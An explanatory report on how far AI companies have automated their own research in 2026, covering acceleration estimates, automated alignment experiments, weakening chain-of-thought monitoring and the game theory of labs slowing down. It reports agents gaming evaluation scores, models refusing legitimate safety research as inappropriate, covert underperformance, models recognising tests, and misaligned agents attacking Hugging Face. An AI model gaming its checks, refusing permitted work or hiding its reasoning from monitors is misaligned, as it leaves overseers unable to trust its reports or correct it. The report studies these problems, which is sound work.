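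No one can yet fully check whether a rival has stopped. IFP wants the government and industry to build test facilities for verification and a data center that inspectors could fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power without the other side's help. The lack of reliable verification methods is a good objection to signing a treaty right away, but also a reason to start developing them now.

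The last assumption is the most doubtful. If full RSI led to loss of control, being first wouldn't help the United States, and a Chinese system that escaped control would threaten China as well. The claim that "nothing else matters" makes sense only if the leading country can control what it builds, and the companies say they don't yet know how to guarantee that. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory is more likely than loss of control, or would be worse, could still choose to race, but would have to defend that judgment.

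Even if Bessent is right about a pause, the government could still require audits, incident reports and regular disclosures about internal use. Companies would have to spend some time and money on these, but they wouldn't have to stop research.

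## How far automation has gone and whether people stay in charge

Toner and colleagues pointed out in January 2026 that almost all evidence about automated research comes from what companies choose to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since released more. Their figures are relevant to whether a company could stop at supervised automation, or whether an automated researcher would only be a step toward full recursive self-improvement (RSI). So far, agents do much of the work while people choose its direction, but it is less clear that people would keep choosing the direction once AI could do that too.

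### What agents do at OpenAI

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each day of human work. OpenAI counted every eight hours of its agents' combined running time as one workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one.

Running time is a poor guide to output, though. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug counts the same as one that does a week's work in the same time. OpenAI also counts some managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, and its data miss some agent use. Use also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

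To measure how often agents finish what researchers ask for, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether they had succeeded. The classifier also estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Counting interventions also treats a quick "use the other dataset" the same as a correction that rescued the whole project. Still, the result suggests that researchers don't simply hand over half a day's work and come back for the answer.

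OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and plans are short. A one-page recommendation to drop a line of research could matter more than 10,000 lines of code.

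### Anthropic's figures, from code to judgment

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the rest comes from other automatic tools. But writing code is only part of research. If researchers had spent half their time on it and AI cut that time to zero, they could at most double their output.

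Staff think they have gained more than that. In March, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams answered a poll, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because its research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Controlled trials would be better, but METR (2026) reported in February that they had become unreliable for measuring productivity gains. It also reported that newer models did seem to speed developers up.

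Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Before releasing each new model, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the result doesn't mean a real training run would speed up 52-fold.

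In September, Anthropic published a broader figure, saying that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. ABC News explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which is roughly a 4 on Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5. The figure doesn't measure Claude's share of Anthropic's progress, because leading a hundred routine tasks may contribute less than choosing one good research direction.

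Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgment directly. It looked at sessions in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of the comparisons. For Mythos Preview in April, the figure was 64%.

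Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win most comparisons overall only if the researchers' choices could have been better in more than about two-thirds of such moments. The test also compared suggestions without trying them out. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either number alone, because both models faced the same moments.

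A whole research project is a harder test for AI than a single next step. In "shadow evaluations" by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents wrote papers on questions from human researchers' own work, and those researchers rejected the papers. People who have studied a question are good at spotting a shallow answer, though they may also favor their own approach. These were first trials, so the result may not hold for later agents.

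### Has progress itself become faster?

Agents could write most of a company's code without changing its pace of progress. From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

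The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

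Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to messier work. This is a serious limitation here because choosing research directions is messy.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

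Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

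Both findings could be correct. Anthropic may have automated its research further, in which case METR's figure for all developers should be lower, as it is. The companies also use different indexes, and Google assessed itself. AI can be important to progress without making it faster, so Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that RSI was a major factor in Google's recent gains need not contradict the company's October report. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

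The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore fairly good, though the size of the speedup is uncertain. There is much less evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration and that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not explain the acceleration.

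Companies also need computing power to test ideas before they train a model, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this explains much of the speedup. In the formula Tadepalli uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

where labor includes work by both people and AI. If AI quadruples the labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 2.1 times faster. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times faster. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had sped up would have every reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

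Whether the speedup came from AI or from more chips matters for control, even if AI could be said to have caused it by being the reason for buying the chips. A model can copy itself but not chips, so someone has to buy them, and a company or government could refuse. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider restricting research compute.

New kinds of model can also speed up progress without doing research themselves. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Scores for reasoning models have been rising roughly two to three times as fast as those for other models. But early reasoning models appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes some of their effect. Reasoning models may explain part of the later acceleration, but probably not all of it.

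Cotra calculates how much faster researchers must be to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra then assumes that labor and research compute matter equally, so tripling the speed of improvement with the same research compute takes nine times as much labor.

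Cotra's own range is about four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She also notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If Tadepalli is right about the extra research compute, the researchers wouldn't need to be nearly that much faster.

### Why people become the slow part

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of that work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to nine, but the other ten don't change, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster overall. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The gain is even smaller if experiments have to wait for chips.

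The project in the table initially takes 60 days of coding and analysis, 30 days of running experiments and 10 days of human decisions. These invented numbers illustrate how much the project's length depends on which steps stay slow.

| Situation | Coding and analysis | Experiments | Decisions | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 days | 30 | 10 | 100 | – |
| AI speeds up everything except decisions | 6 | 3 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 times |
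| Experiments also stay slow because chips are limited | 6 | 30 | 10 | 46 | 2.2 times |
| Chips are limited, but the company doubles its supply | 6 | 15 | 10 | 31 | 3.2 times |
| AI speeds up everything, including decisions | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| AI makes the decisions, but chips are limited | 6 | 30 | 1 | 37 | 2.7 times |

At the start, people's decisions take up a tenth of the project's time. Once AI has sped up everything else, they take up more than half, and a company could nearly double its speed again by letting AI make them. If chips are the bottleneck, though, taking people out makes the project only about 24% faster. Limited computing power therefore slows automated research and also means a company loses less speed by keeping people in charge.

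In real projects, agents can write code for one experiment while another is running, and they may find ways to run experiments on fewer chips. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic already has far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Choosing well among ideas matters more when only some of them can get computing time.

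### Explosion or plateau

On September 28, Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper on the intelligence explosion with Pachocki and others, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer and an Anthropic co-founder. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they describe one scenario in which AI makes a year's worth of advances in weeks. They estimate that once models do research as well as experts, a developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

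Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors say such an explosion is far from certain, because limited computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. They want governments to have more insight into automated research and ways to pause or slow it, because "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

Others have read METR's findings as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI) could begin soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. In June, Anthropic pointed to growth in the length of software tasks that models can finish at least half the time. That length had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12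 hours two years later, and was doubling roughly every four months.

But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers saw only "signs of life" that it soon might. An extrapolation to full RSI assumes that AI will improve at this work about as quickly as it improved at coding. It might, but we can't tell from measurements of coding.

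Anthropic builds its answer on Clark's point that most progress is incremental. It argues that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work than before, and acceleration would still compound. That claim is too strong if choosing problems remains a slow step, because under Amdahl's law that step would limit the gain from speeding up everything else. The argument is stronger if Claude also learns to choose problems. Anthropic thinks "research taste" may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes.

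Toner and colleagues, whose July 2025 workshop took place at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that new data might not settle the dispute, because each side has different assumptions about how AI research works. The arithmetic above is an example. Progress at twice the old speed fits the table's third row, and it also fits Tadepalli's formula if AI has multiplied labor by about 3.5. But the two give very different results if AI supplies a million times as much labor while the number of chips stays the same. In the table, experiments still take 30 days, so research can never be more than about 3.3 times faster than before AI. Under Tadepalli's formula, research would be about 2,000 times faster, if the formula still held at such an extreme.

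Better data could narrow the range, for instance by showing how much a laboratory slows down when it has many agents but few spare chips. Toner and colleagues want companies to report such indicators regularly. Despite their disagreements, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that preparations should begin now.

### Could a company stop at supervised automation?

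Companies currently have a commercial reason to keep people in charge. If researchers usually make important decisions better than models do, a laboratory that removed them would waste computing power on bad ideas. Companies give up little by keeping human control because it also improves the research.

That would change if models became better at choosing what to do. People would then slow the work down without improving it, and a company would keep them involved only for safety or because a law required it. A company could still stop at supervised automation while rivals pushed ahead, but it would give up more by stopping as its automated researcher improved.

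Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. Toner and colleagues accept that people could, in principle, closely oversee what AI contributes, but say that researchers already find it hard to fully understand the output of today's systems. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, researchers now ask one another for technical help less often because agents are so good at fixing problems. That saves time, but researchers who discuss problems less may understand less about how their systems work. People could then still approve every major decision while supervising the work in name only.

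Weston and Foerster propose "co-improvement" to prevent this. Developers would build benchmarks and training data for doing research with people, as they already do for coding, so that the researchers' understanding improves along with the AI. Instead of just running an experiment, as an autonomous agent would, a model trained this way might describe two possible experiments and explain what each would reveal.

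Weston and Foerster expect this collaboration to be faster as well as safer, because AI and people are currently good at different things. That expectation is reasonable while the difference lasts, and OpenAI's figures on interventions suggest that it still does. But they also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, which would gradually remove the advantage in speed. Their paper argues for a position and doesn't test whether models trained to collaborate keep researchers better informed.

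They also concede that co-improvement, if it succeeds, would end in a superintelligence able to improve itself. They hope to gain more chances to guide the process along the way. A company that followed their advice would still have to decide whether to let the AI work alone.

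## Whether automated research would help safety keep up

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. This depends on AI doing the alignment work that matters and on people being able to check it. For safety to keep up, alignment research also has to speed up at least as much as the research that makes models more capable, and even an equal speedup would not close a gap that already exists. Experiments in 2026 showed that AI can do some alignment research well, but the evidence is less encouraging on whether people can check that work and whether alignment research will speed up enough.

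### Training a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the people. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the intended task without copying the mistakes.

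Researchers score the result by how much of the "performance gap" the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model is right 70% of the time after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered half the gap.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a task in which the models had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude agents then proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings on a forum. Within five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they recovered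 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours. These two were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep adjusting a method until it did well on that particular test. Even so, $22 an hour is very cheap for research of this kind.

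The agents' methods worked less well outside the original experiment. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the paper says it had recovered 78% of the original gap, so the method that reached 97% may not have been tested in production. The researchers suspect that their simple way of scoring explains the small gain, and they tried only one idea.

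The headline numbers also don't show the work people did in choosing the problem, building the scoring system and giving each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the two researchers. Anthropic says the problem it picked was "unusually well-suited to automation" because success could be measured by a single number.

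Some agents gamed that number anyway. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from having ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Agents could then save researchers a lot of time, but only on problems that already have a good test.

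### Fixing flaws that have a score

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. Claude agents worked on ten known flaws, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). For each flaw, five agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks, but the researchers hid one to check that the model had really changed.

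The agents' leading methods improved the hidden score for all ten flaws, and the gains persisted on larger models. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising fixes. Their ideas covered seven of the flaws, and the agents beat the best human idea for each, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

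In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten flaws. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is some of the best evidence so far for the plan Marks described, in which AI systems learn to align their successors.

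However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the same audit that measured the result. The audit also covered only those ten flaws. An agent can't improve the score for a flaw that nobody has noticed or learned to measure, and the most important flaws in a much more capable model may be of that kind.

Chen and colleagues also worry about how long experiments will take. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training. If a flaw appears only after a model has been working for several days, each test will take days too. They expect alignment research might then improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

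### Judgments that are hard to check

Alignment research also includes questions that no benchmark can settle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Deciding what an experiment on current models implies about future ones is a fuzzy task. Developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they test it in safer settings and judge what the results mean.

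Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could mislead people about safety even if the AI isn't trying to deceive them. Developers train models partly on human approval, so models learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, and the errors left in it tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

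Even sound studies can together support a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies find a new model safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would hide the flaw from every study. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 10%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption because they have the same training and blind spots.

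Scientists usually discover such errors when later experiments fail. In alignment, that failure might be a misaligned system that a company has already deployed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He proposes starting with work that people can check through experiments or mathematical proof. AI could do a huge amount of this work, and the results could help researchers safely automate the more conceptual work. Anthropic similarly hopes that a weak-to-strong supervision method that worked across many subjects might help train agents to judge fuzzier research.

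Bowkis and colleagues see a difficulty with the last step. A developer would need to know that an agent's skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check, and can't measure this directly if nobody can reliably grade them. Another approach is to break a hard judgment into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate it in front of a person. Someone would still have to weigh the easier judgments and work out which of them share an assumption. Carlsmith's plan is still a good place to start, because the checkable work is useful in itself. But a company shouldn't count on success at that work carrying over to the harder work until someone has shown that it does.

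### Whether AI does safety research faithfully

An AI system might also do safety research badly on purpose. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) by using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no sabotage, but two of the Anthropic models often refused to help with some safety research as inappropriate, such as work that would make AI less autonomous. Open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but it could still slow safety research more than it slows other work.

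The result is only partly reassuring, because the models could distinguish these simulations from ordinary use when asked, and a model that misbehaved only when confident of getting away with it might have passed. The institute has since tested four newer Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), current models don't appear to sabotage research of their own accord, although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming, and auditors have trouble spotting sabotage when it occurs.

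### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker check

One way to catch bad research by an AI agent is to read the agent's chain of thought. Chen and colleagues did this in their August study and found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on developers not rewarding the reasoning itself, which is the main reason OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users. In 2025, researchers from several companies, including Pachocki, recommended further work on such monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that some misbehavior would go undetected. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. But the related paper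 by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, cautioned that the method might stop working if training changes or models grow further.

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI also called it reassuring that its models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. By September 2026, they had become better at it, which was one reason Pachocki gave why OpenAI could rely less on the method. Another reason was that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from pressure to look good.

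According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's own documentation shows that monitoring works substantially less well on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki says that Astra is also significantly better aligned than Sol. Both can be true, but weaker monitoring makes it harder to confirm that alignment has improved.

Pachocki doesn't think the problem is hopeless. OpenAI is working on monitors that look at activity inside the network as well as at the written reasoning. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what such monitors might add. In about 1% of transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test, but signals inside the network suggested that it had recognized a test in about 29%. Researchers who relied on the written reasoning would have missed nearly all of those cases. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress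 in general, which assumes that companies will wait until they have that confidence.

### Whether capability research would gain more

The Mythos Preview figures come from *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* by Simon Lermen (2026), who doubts that alignment research could keep up. He argues that automation favors capability research because capability results are easier to score. An agent with an idea for making a model better at coding can check it by running a coding test. On one well-known test, SWE-bench Verified, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. A model can't easily fake the ability to fix a bug, but it can behave well because it knows it is being tested.

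Alignment researchers also have to settle questions that capability researchers don't face, such as what an AI should do when the people instructing it disagree. A reliable AI overseer could help people supervise all this research, but alignment researchers have yet to produce one.

Lermen estimates that ten thousand AI agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that. The people overseeing the agents wouldn't need to read everything, just as a manager doesn't read every email in a company, but they would have to trust an AI to choose what they saw.

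Others have noticed the same imbalance. Chan and colleagues also thought safety might be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Pachocki says current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. According to *ReSI* (2026), which describes a system for automating safety improvements, existing self-improving systems have mainly targeted coding and research tasks.

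Still, both capability and alignment research include some work that is easy to measure and some that is hard. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites the view that AI can more easily speed up safety work such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses than safety work such as imagining new threats. Capability researchers also have to make hard judgments about what to try next, and they may have to wait for enormous training runs, whereas Sonnet 5's best attempt at aligning the early Opus 4.8 used only about 2,400 training examples. Lermen's argument makes it likely that capability research would gain more from automation, but he doesn't estimate how much more.

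Suppose a company divides its resources equally between capability and alignment research and makes one research-year of progress a year in each. Automation then makes capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. After a year, the company has made four research-years of progress on capabilities and two on alignment, so alignment research has fallen two research-years behind despite moving faster than before.

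The table shows what could change that result, assuming that progress in each field is proportional to the resources it gets.

| Situation | Capability research-years | Alignment research-years |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 1 |
| Automation speeds up capability research four times and alignment research twice | 4 | 2 |
| The company also moves resources, so that alignment gets two-thirds | 2.7 | 2.7 |
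| The company instead stops capability research for half the year | 2 | 2 |
| Better tests make alignment research four times faster as well | 4 | 4 |
| Every two research-years of capability work also bring one of alignment progress | 4 | 4 |

Equal years of alignment work and capability progress would be enough only if each year of capability progress required no more than a year of alignment work. If more capable models are harder to align, the company would need more alignment work than that. It might need less if one good alignment method worked on many generations of models.

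Moving resources to safety work is the change most clearly within a company's control. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI spent about two and a half weeks using most of the computing power in its Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments to test safety and security improvements. But when it restricted work on Astra again in August, researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A company can reassign chips quickly, but they won't necessarily go to safety unless someone decides that they should. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a company can't also use that computing power to serve customers or advance the frontier.

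The last row of the table is close to Pachocki's argument that advances in alignment have tended to come with general progress in AI. If that continues, separating the two kinds of research makes the outlook seem worse than it is. But one of his examples, chain-of-thought monitoring, now also supports the opposite conclusion, because better reasoning models are making it less reliable. General progress would help alignment keep up only if it produced new alignment methods faster than it made existing ones unreliable.

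## Whether a company can slow down alone

A company can give alignment research time to catch up by slowing its work on capabilities, but most companies doubt that this would achieve much unless their rivals slowed down too. OpenAI argued in November that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That argument combines the claim that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone with the claim that the world would gain little if it did. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, so both claims can be tested.

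### Two companies deciding whether to race

Suppose companies A and B each choose between racing and slowing down. The table shows how much each company wants each outcome, taking into account profit, influence and the risk of catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | A 3, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |
| A races, B slows down | A 4, B 1 | A 3, B 1 |
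| A slows down, B races | A 1, B 4 | A 1, B 3 |
| Both race | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

In the assurance game, A still prefers to race if B races, but prefers to slow down if B slows down. A company might have these preferences if it saw little value in being first to build an uncontrollable system. Once both companies are doing the same thing, neither gains by switching alone, so they can both stay slow but can also get stuck racing.

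A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 1 + 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is more than one half. If slowing down alone would ruin A, and A scored that outcome −2 instead of 1, slowing down would be better only if A were more than 80% sure that B would slow down too.

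In July, Axios described the laboratories as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does better by racing even if its rivals slow down. A company in that position would have no reason to keep the promise Anthropic made in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did. That promise fits an assurance game, in which each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do too.

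Such a company might still make the promise, hoping that its rivals would believe it. Anthropic's statement is therefore stronger evidence of the preferences it wants others to think it has than of its actual preferences. Anthropic could also be sincere and still race. If B has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, B will race whatever A does, and A's best response is to race as well.

If every company has assurance preferences, a reliable way to check on one another may be enough, since each wants to slow down once it can see the others doing so. If even one company lacks them, checking will reveal that it is racing but won't stop it, so someone has to make racing less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma, a 1.5-point penalty for racing would be enough. A would then get 2.5 points for racing if B slowed down and 0.5 if B raced, so A would do better by slowing down in both cases.

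Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. One can slow down for a few weeks, see whether the others follow, and then decide what to do next, which is much less risky than stopping for a year.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

Employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let developers "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures soon afterward, including Pachocki's and that of Ilya Sutskever of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. The total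 later reached 1,386.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and they could not commit their employers to anything. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes its statement that AI might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Mowshowitz thought the groundwork had to be laid before an emergency, because companies and governments that waited for one might be unable to coordinate or might have to use "much worse mechanisms".

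By September 11, Altman had gone further, telling staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The next day, Amodei (2026) published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

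He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" of evidence about what goes wrong. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

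His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

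Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down but doesn't itself slow anything down. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The second step requires the other companies to cooperate and, because of legal barriers, some kinds of coordination also require help from the government.

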